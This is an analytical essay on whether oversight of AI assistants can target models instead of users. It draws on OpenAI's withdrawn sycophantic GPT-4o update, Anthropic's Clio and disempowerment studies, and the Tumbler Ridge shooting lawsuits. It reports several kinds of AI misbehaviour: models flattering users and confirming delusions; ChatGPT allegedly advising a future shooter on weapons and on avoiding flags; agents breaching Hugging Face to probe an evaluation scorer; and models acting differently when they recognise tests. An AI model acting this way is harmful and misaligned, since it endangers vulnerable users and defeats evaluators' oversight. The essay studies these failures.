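Marlinspike set out his proposal in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on 10 October 2026 and published on 25 November as Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reported the argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

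1. To police misuse, AI companies score everything their clients do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers.
2. Doing this to everybody is mass surveillance, and more efficient than any earlier kind.
3. A developer can detect a model's bad tendencies in the model itself.
4. The monitoring should therefore target models and leave the people who use them alone.

The first premise describes common practice reasonably well, but companies can police misuse in other ways. They can train a model to refuse, or run classifiers inside an enclave, as Meta appears to do, so that nobody learns anything about the client. Whether scoring amounts to surveillance therefore depends on who receives the results, and Marlinspike's accusation is strongest against services that pass flagged chats to people. Constantin adds a September report by The Next Web that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations.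 Marlinspike calls such a conversation "a huge group chat" that feels like a private talk with a friend.

Even if all three premises are true, monitoring models cannot do everything that monitoring clients does. Tests can show that a model refuses to help plan an attack, but they cannot identify the client who asked. Marlinspike may be willing to accept that loss, since the interview's summary mentions his view that law enforcement should be kept deliberately imperfect. Overseeing advice does not involve the same loss, because the overseer wants to know about the model, not the client. For that purpose, the argument depends almost entirely on the third premise.

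Marlinspike proposes that AI companies train narrow models, each of which detects one kind of behaviour, and use them to check the general models. For the savings adviser described earlier, one narrow model might detect only recommendations that favour the owner's fund. As Constantin reports it, the proposal does not specify what the narrow models would take as input. Checking answers to invented questions would not reduce any client's privacy, but checking live answers would expose information about clients, because an answer about how to come off an antidepressant reveals the question. A check on live answers would have to run inside the enclave and release only totals, or it would recreate the surveillance that Marlinspike objects to.

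Cowen asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts, and noted that OpenAI's AI had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marlinspike said it does count. The breach partly supports him. The agents responsible were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so scoring clients for badness would not have stopped them.

### How OpenAI missed a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered clients. The case helps test the third premise because OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release and could read the conversations afterwards.

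OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether clients like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can reward agreement because clients sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

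The table lists OpenAI's checks and considers whether the operator of a sealed service could have carried out the same ones.

| Check | What happened | On a sealed service |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy | Possible |
| Safety tests that could block a release | They looked mostly for direct harm by malicious clients | Possible |
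| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Possible |
| Trial with a small number of clients | Those clients seemed to like the update | Possible if only totals leave the enclave |
| Monitoring after release | The fault was clear within two days | Limited to counts and what clients choose to share |

The second row shows how a company's own procedures can treat overseeing clients differently from overseeing advice. OpenAI could have stopped the release over a malicious client, but not easily over a model that encouraged a distressed client's worst ideas. It did test answers about suicide and health, but it used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company then chose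 good numbers over the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Clients had been complaining in public. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one case in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it provided. This was in effect a test purchase, and it would have worked equally well on a sealed service. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that several journalists had contacted him about the story by 30 April.

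In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the fuller account, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even where the only evidence is a tester's impression. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned trials in which volunteers would give direct feedback before some launches. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

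The operator of a sealed service would probably have learned of this fault too, because clients saw the flattery on their screens and could copy, publish or report it. The operator would have had more trouble working out how common it was and which subjects prompted it. Anthropic later learned which subjects made Claude most sycophantic by running automated graders over real conversations.

The number of public complaints would also have depended on the size of the service. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 10,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 50,000 complaints. At the same rate, a sealed service with 20,000 users would have had two, which its operator could reasonably have dismissed as a matter of taste.

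On the other hand, sealing would have made one suspected cause, training on clients' ratings, less likely. A developer needs the answers that clients rated, and a sealed operator does not have them unless clients share them. But if Confer runs an open-weight model, as heise assumed, sealing protects its clients less, because another company trained the model and may have used ratings from its own, unsealed service.

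### What testing before release can establish

Clean test results support a fairly narrow statistical claim. If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction *p* of questions of some kind, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 1,000 and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So 3,000 clean tests are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, if the test questions resemble the real ones and the grader recognises harmful answers. This might be enough for a small service. But if each of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT in a week asked one question, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 300,000 harmful answers.

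More tests of the same kind would have given GPT-4o the same good results, because the graders were not looking for sycophancy. Marlinspike's narrow models would have this problem too, because someone has to think of a behaviour before training a model to spot it.

The test questions may also differ from real use in important ways. Many tests ask the model a single question, while clients often argue with the answer. Anthropic's study found Claude twice as likely to be sycophantic where clients pushed back. A test that ended after Claude's first answer would have missed any sycophancy the pushback caused. A tester can script some objections, but it is harder to imitate a client who returns every evening for three months. Writing about GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

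Memory gives a model details about a client that a blank test account lacks. OpenAI saw cases in which stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A tester can invent a client with a history, but has to guess which histories cause trouble. Personalisation on Confer's paid plan could raise the same problem, whereas Incognito Chat avoids it by starting each session without memory.

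An operator's instructions can change the advice without any change to the model. On the Sunday night of the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI reduced the flattery by rewriting the system prompt, without replacing the model. Tests of the weights alone would have given identical results before and after. An operator could also make an adviser worse this way. For example, the savings adviser's underlying model could pass every test, and the owner could then add a sentence about its own fund to the system prompt.

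Web search creates a similar problem over time. A model that answers questions about ibuprofen well in March may find a supplement seller's misleading page in June and repeat its claims. The developer could not have tested for this page before release because it did not exist yet. Regular testing after release would help, but it has to use the live service or a faithful copy of its search system.

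A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it gives careful answers only to questions that look like an examiner's, its scores are poor evidence of what clients receive. The Hugging Face breach shows that a model's behaviour can be directed at the test itself. METR concluded in its August 2026 report on the incident that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is quite different from an adviser that flatters clients and behaves well for examiners, and GPT-4o did not need to treat examiners differently to pass its tests. The breach still weakens any argument that rests on test scores alone. The obvious remedy is to make test questions indistinguishable from real ones, which requires the tester to know what real clients write.

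### The reply from Marlinspike's side

A defender of the proposal can point out that OpenAI's access to conversations did not prevent the GPT-4o release. The model tended to flatter, and some expert testers sensed something wrong without reading any client's chats. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave too little weight to the testers' concerns. It could have fixed both problems without reading private conversations. On this reading, the incident supports the third premise, because the fault was detectable in the model itself.

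Open-weight models strengthen the reply. Anyone who downloads the same weights can run thousands of test conversations, some of them hundreds of messages long. Testers can add invented memories, try different operator instructions and insert misleading search results. They don't need the operator's permission, and the operator can't give them special treatment because it never sees the test. OpenAI changed GPT-4o overnight, but a developer can't change a copy that someone else has downloaded, so a second team can repeat the work on the same model.

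Outsiders already run tests like this, though the clearest example concerns hacking. Willison (2026) quotes a report by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 100 randomly selected tasks about attacking software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. The previous version, GLM-5.2, never succeeded. Anthropic measured this dangerous new ability in a rival's model, and compared it across versions, without asking for any client's data. The same approach could compare how often two versions of a model give in when a client pushes back.

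"Anyone" is a slight exaggeration. Tinfoil lists GLM-5.3 at 743 billion parameters, which would fill about 370 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more memory than a normal laptop has. A university or a consumer group could rent suitable servers, but it would have to test the compressed version that Tinfoil serves, in which some parameters have lower numerical precision. Compression could change some answers, so results for the original weights might not apply exactly.

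For Confer's clients to benefit from outside monitoring of models, the company would have to name its models, prove that the enclave runs those exact weights, and publish the standing instructions and any rules for memory and search. These disclosures would not expose any conversations. They might help competitors, and they would let people search for wordings that defeat the safeguards, but a service that asks outsiders to monitor models instead of clients has to tell them which models it uses.

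Testers would still need some information from real use. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o incident that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that it had not thought to test for. A sealed operator can get some of this information from volunteers who share chats, or from trials like the ones OpenAI proposed. This would suit Marlinspike's general outlook, since according to the interview's summary he makes a tentative case for surveillance based on consent over centralised surveillance. Volunteers can show testers which faults to look for, and the testers can then measure them in a downloaded model. The method works less well for faults that clients do not notice and testers have not imagined, such as a slight bias towards one fund in advice to people who never compare fees.

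## Anthropic's studies of real conversations in aggregate

To find faults that clients do not notice and testers did not anticipate, someone has to look at what an assistant tells large numbers of real clients. Anthropic uses AI models to analyze Claude conversations and shows its analysts only descriptions of groups of conversations. This is possible because consumer chats stay readable on its servers for a limited time, so its studies are a good guide to what could not be learned about a service whose operator cannot read its chats.

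### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. Clio takes a sample of conversations, up to two million or so in the published runs, and processes it in six steps:

1. A Claude model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the client asked for, in a short summary that leaves out private details.
2. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
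3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the surviving groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones.

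If several hundred clients asked in different words whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, an analyst might see one group called "advise on drug interactions", its size and the languages people used, but would not see anyone's question. Analyzing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024.

The question used in the first step limits what an analyst can find. The 2024 paper mostly examined what task the client wanted done, so its results describe what clients do. A group called "advise on savings products" would not reveal which funds the assistant recommended. To expose the savings adviser described earlier, an analyst would have to ask which fund the client heard about in each conversation, then compare the counts across kinds of client. Clio can make such comparisons, but someone has to suspect the fault first.

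Anthropic also uses Clio to oversee clients. For these safety runs, it switches off two of the main protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. One run exposed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam, though none of their conversations had broken the rules on its own.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

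To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% expected from guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations that covered several topics. These omissions matter for personal advice because a client in difficulty may well move from money to health to a marriage in one conversation.

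A model scored text for privacy from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, meaning the text could describe a few thousand people, was acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts failed, compared with about 1.5% after summarisation and none of the final group descriptions. The scoring model was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained planted fictional private details.

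These results are encouraging but not a guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal protections such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free-text descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper from outside the company, treats Clio's output as a possible source of private information for an attacker.

In its 2026 research, Anthropic added a stage to Clio in which a stronger model grades each conversation for a particular fault. This lets researchers use Clio to check what Claude tells clients, as well as to learn what clients want. Outside researchers have also used another of the company's tools, Anthropic Insights.

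### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might leave people less in charge of their own lives. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

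A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. It counted disempowerment as *actualised* only where the text contained signs of it, such as a client returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first set aside conversations in which the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical work, and those in which the client had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on three scales. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the paper:

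| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The client systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The client hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

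The figures for reality distortion are the most useful evidence about the quality of advice, because that scale depends mostly on what Claude writes. The other two scales depend heavily on how much the client delegates to Claude, so a client who lets Claude plan everything could count as a severe case even if the plans were good.

In some of the severe cases, clients believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them that this was "CONFIRMED". In others, it agreed that the client was a prophet or a divine being. Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, it endorsed what the client already believed or gave precise answers about things it could not know, such as what another person was thinking. Most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion escalated as they went on.

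The problems were most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, as did roughly 5% of those about health and about society and culture. (Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5% for relationships, but the same areas rank highest.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the client was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, and rates on the three scales rose with vulnerability.

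Signs of actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. Some of these clients had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Signs of actualised action distortion appeared in 0.018%, typically when a client had sent a message Claude wrote and then felt that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may not return to the chat to say so.

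The severe rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but this counts as agreement even if the model graded a conversation severe and the human graded it moderate. On the reality scale, the model graded about five times as many conversations moderate as severe. If it had wrongly graded a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of its severe cases would be mistakes, although severe conversations wrongly graded lower would offset some of these in the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They also note that the group descriptions did not always match the transcripts, that other companies' assistants may behave differently, and that they studied each conversation in isolation and could not follow a person over time.

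### How clients rated these conversations

Clients can give Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends Anthropic the whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average.

Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings fell below average when clients appeared to have acted or judged against their own values. But clients who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. An overseer who relied on complaints would hear from many clients who regretted sending a text message but few who had come to believe in a conspiracy.

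Ratings like these are also risky to train on, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues checked one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and looked at which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top-scoring answers barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. Training on these scores would therefore not have caused the problem, at least on those prompts, but would not have corrected it either.

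In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common during the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish a cause. Clients may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, clients report fewer of them and other problems make up a larger share of the ratings. The study used rated conversations for this comparison because Anthropic does not keep ordinary chats long enough.

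### Why the counts need so many conversations

Anyone who read a chat in which Claude confirmed a delusion would see that something had gone wrong, but could not tell whether it was an isolated case or one of thousands. If severe reality distortion occurs in one in 1,300 conversations, a person who read 100 random conversations would have a 93% chance of finding none. They would need to read about 3,900 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For severe action distortion, at one in 6,000, they would need to read about 18,000.

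Measuring a rate to within about 10% requires roughly 100 cases, which means 130,000 conversations for severe reality distortion and 600,000 for severe action distortion. Comparing areas of life requires even more conversations. The 1.5 million conversations in the study contained about 1,150 severe cases of reality distortion, an average of only about 100 for each of the 11 areas.

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate that 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

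### What Anthropic did with a finding

Sycophancy is common enough to measure in a much smaller sample. In the April 2026 study of personal guidance described earlier, Anthropic found that relationship questions produced the largest number of sycophantic answers. Part of the cause was that clients challenged Claude more often, in 21% of relationship conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

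Anthropic identified typical forms of this pressure, such as large amounts of one-sided detail, and built them into artificial conversations for training later models. To test the result, it took real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic and gave the new model the opening part of each, with the earlier Claude's replies presented as its own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with their previous replies. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

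An operator that cannot read its clients' chats could have done much of this work, because the training conversations were artificial and the test used only conversations that clients had shared through the feedback button. Anthropic needed its wider traffic to learn that relationships were the main problem area and that pushback made the problem worse. Now that Anthropic has published both findings, such an operator can test for the same weakness.

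### Objections to studies by the developer

The developer chooses which questions to study. Anthropic has studied whether Claude flatters people and whether it weakens their judgement, and has published unfavourable findings. A company has less reason to study whether its assistant favours the company's own products, and outsiders would not know if it had done so without publishing the answer. Claude models also did the grading, so any blind spot they share with the Claude models under study would not appear in the results. The published studies cover only consumer accounts, so they would not include a bank's savings adviser built on Claude.

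Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations, but Sharma and colleagues released their prompts and grading scales, so another company can run the same study on its own assistant. *Who's in Charge?* was included in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, whose reviewers could assess the method but presumably could not check the transcripts. The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR partly addresses this problem. The three groups chose their own research questions, and Anthropic published the aggregate data from each project. Anthropic believes it is the first AI developer to let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data, though it still picked the partners, supplied the tool and kept some contractual right of review.

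Clio also does not make the conversations unreadable to Anthropic. A small number of authorised staff can open individual records, so clients' confidentiality is still protected only by contract.

### Conversations that clients donate

Independent researchers can bypass the developer by asking clients for their chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers much the same harm as Anthropic's reality-distortion scale, but uses logs from 19 people. Most came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers reviewed every transcript by hand. Journalists had referred some of the participants after investigating the events in the logs, and their reporting corroborated those events.

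Anthropic's researchers had no such check on what happened outside the chat. But the 19 people who donated their logs volunteered because of harm, so their cases cannot show how common the harm is. The two studies are best used together. The donated logs help establish that such spirals happen and have consequences, and the aggregate study indicates roughly how often an assistant behaves in a way that could contribute to one.

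People who donate their chats also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with participants in the same survey who did not. Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being and those who used the chatbot more intensively were less likely to. The donated chats therefore overrepresented people with lower well-being and underrepresented the heaviest users. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results accordingly. The method depends on statistical assumptions that are hard to check, and it requires survey answers from the people who refused to donate.

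Researchers can at least stop donors from choosing which chats to hand over. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates each gave a full export of their account in return for $10. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people through the research platform Prolific and made donating their conversations a condition of taking part. The participants donated over 120,000 conversations, an average of more than 400 each. At Claude's rate, about 90 of those would involve severe reality distortion. But these cases could easily come from a handful of people, so the sample is much less informative than 120,000 conversations from different clients. People with something to hide can also decline to join.

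Donated chats may lack the operator's instructions as well. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) drew on 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, of which 145 remained after the researchers removed role-play and very short exchanges. The transcripts did not include the settings that users or platforms had given each chatbot, so the researchers could not easily tell the platform's behaviour from that of a particular character. If chats with the savings adviser had the same gap, researchers would not see the sentence in the system prompt about the owner's fund. The study also used 386 transcripts from an experiment in which 110 people talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks. The researchers knew how that chatbot was set up, but they could not be sure that a commercial one behaves the same way.

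### When only part of the traffic is readable

A service can seal some conversations and leave others readable, as Meta does by offering Incognito Chat alongside its ordinary assistant. What an overseer can learn then depends more on how conversations come to be readable than on how many do.

A small random sample would still be useful. One per cent of the conversations in the disempowerment study is 15,000, which would contain about 12 severe cases of reality distortion, give or take three or four. That is too few to compare areas of life, but enough to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100. However, the operator would have to tell clients that any chat had a 1% chance of being readable, which might deter the people with the most sensitive questions.

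If clients choose whether their conversations can be read, the sample can mislead. In an invented example, a service handles 1,000 conversations, 50 of them about relationships. Problems like Claude's occur in 8% of those 50 and in 0.5% of the other 950, so the overall rate is just under 0.9%. The service then introduces a sealed mode, and four in five of the clients with relationship questions switch to it. Among the conversations still readable, the rate is just under 0.6%. An overseer who tracked only those conversations would think the assistant had improved by a third, although it had not changed.

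Client reports could also mislead an overseer about which problems are most common. In Anthropic's data, signs of actualised reality distortion were more than two and a half times as common as signs of actualised action distortion. If 10% of clients who regretted an action reported it, but only 1% of clients who had adopted a false belief did, the overseer would receive nearly four reports about actions for every report about beliefs. It might then put most of its effort into the rarer problem.

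An overseer could correct for part of this if the sealed system released a count of conversations by topic. The overseer could then give extra weight to the few readable conversations about relationships, which would recover the right overall rate in the example. But this works only if the clients who stayed in the readable mode resemble those who left it. Vulnerable people may have the strongest reasons to want privacy, and in Anthropic's data their conversations went wrong most often.

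## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a developer that could read the conversations

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. She had talked to ChatGPT for months. OpenAI could read both sides of those conversations, yet it missed some things and decided not to act on others. It had closed her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

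### From the flag to the shooting

Nobody disputes the main events. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and staff reviewed it. According to one complaint, quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI deactivated the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. The company says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

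OpenAI says it did not call the police because the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that management overruled the team. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 also allege that it was overruled by the department responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role.

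No court has tested either version of events. The number of employees who wanted to call the police is also uncertain. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) quotes Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived with severe injuries, as saying there were 12. Infobae's summary of the plaintiffs' case mentions two reviewers. Both could be right if two people reviewed the account and others joined the discussion later.

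In November OpenAI told the court that the school was not mentioned in any of more than 10,000 messages. It also said that use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day afterwards. The province and the local school district count more than 29,000 messages in the full history, so OpenAI's figure may leave out ChatGPT's replies. If the school never came up, a call to the police in June could have warned them about a person without identifying a target.

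The public learned what ChatGPT had said mainly from the magazine Mother Jones. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) recounts that the magazine reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged. In November, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later suggested improvements. Vennavally-Rao (2026) wrote in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist behind the September report was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

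According to the complaint, OpenAI flagged what the client was doing. It is not publicly known whether the reviewers also noticed anything wrong with ChatGPT's answers. A ban would not have corrected such a fault, because it leaves the model unchanged for everyone else.

OpenAI resisted wider access to the conversations. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, complained that the company would not give the chat history to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In court, OpenAI asked to keep all of it sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on 3 December. She allowed narrow redactions, such as tactical advice about weapons, according to CityNews'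 *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She refused to redact possible sexual content because a central issue is how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

The order will let outsiders examine the advice, but it will also make a teenager's private conversations public. The judge noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in them. The client is dead, and the only party arguing for confidentiality was the company whose product the conversations may discredit.

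### What OpenAI and Canada changed

The Canadian government demanded safety changes in February, and OpenAI committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Newsday. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

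OpenAI also said that it had strengthened its safeguards and improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. On 28 April it published its rule for referrals, which The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) summarises. The company notifies the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health experts help assess borderline cases. Reviewers who took "imminent" literally might still decline to refer someone who talked about gun violence eight months before acting.

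Canada's AI Safety Institute began assessing OpenAI's safety protocols in the spring. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school. In November Sharma, leaving office after an election defeat, complained that "big tech has been left to regulate itself". She called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that his government would continue the lawsuit and keep pushing Ottawa for changes to the Criminal Code.

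### Two theories of what OpenAI did wrong

On 29 April 2026 the families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. Their lawyers chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. By November the court had 41 suits before it, including the province's and the school district's.

In the April suits, the families accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. According to Michigan Public (2026), they also allege that GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025, played a crucial role. The families want damages and a court order requiring referrals to the police. Gebala's suit also seeks an order that OpenAI keep out clients whose accounts it has closed for violent misuse.

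These claims combine the theory that OpenAI knew a client was dangerous and failed to warn anyone with the theory that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the harm. The families could still argue that OpenAI should have called the police even if ChatGPT had refused every request and urged Van Rootselaar to get help. If OpenAI had called the police in June, they could still sue over what ChatGPT told her on the second account.

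Two earlier cases about teenagers' suicides rest mainly on the second theory. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let product-liability claims about the app's design proceed. The case settled in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test her reasoning.

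The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he had talked to ChatGPT for months. Christakis and Swire recorded no settlement of the case in May 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged Adam's messages, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents both his family and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Like the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the case therefore draws on what the company knew, but here the person at risk was the client.

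Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The state also sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe and failing to warn of its dangers. Victims' families and survivors have also sued, and OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss their amended complaints, according to a 25 November report, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

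In November, OpenAI asked for the Tumbler Ridge cases to be dismissed, arguing that it had no duty to warn, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service" rather than a product. The last two arguments target the second theory. If courts accept them, a company could escape much of its liability for bad advice whether or not it can read the conversations. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, wrote that the cases could let US courts decide definitively whether such conversations are protected speech. The California court may not decide that question, because OpenAI also wants the cases heard in British Columbia. Judge Corley set a hearing on that request for 17 December 2026.

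### "No knowledge, no liability"

Christakis and Swire use this phrase for a legal side effect of sealed processing. Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer's liability depends largely on what it knew or should have known.
2. Monitoring gives it knowledge, and also leaves a record that plaintiffs can use to prove that knowledge.
3. A developer that seals its service has neither the knowledge nor the record.

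If the premises hold, a developer lowers its exposure to lawsuits by sealing conversations and raises it by monitoring them carefully. The first premise holds much better for some legal claims than for others, as the table shows for California law.

| Claim | What plaintiffs must show about the developer | Likely effect of sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | It actually knew of the planned wrong and gave substantial help | Very large, because nobody at the company would know |
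| Failure to warn | It owed a duty, and knew or should have known of the danger | Large, because there would be no flag or review to cite |
| Negligent design | A reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and built the system differently | Small, because tests can show what was foreseeable |
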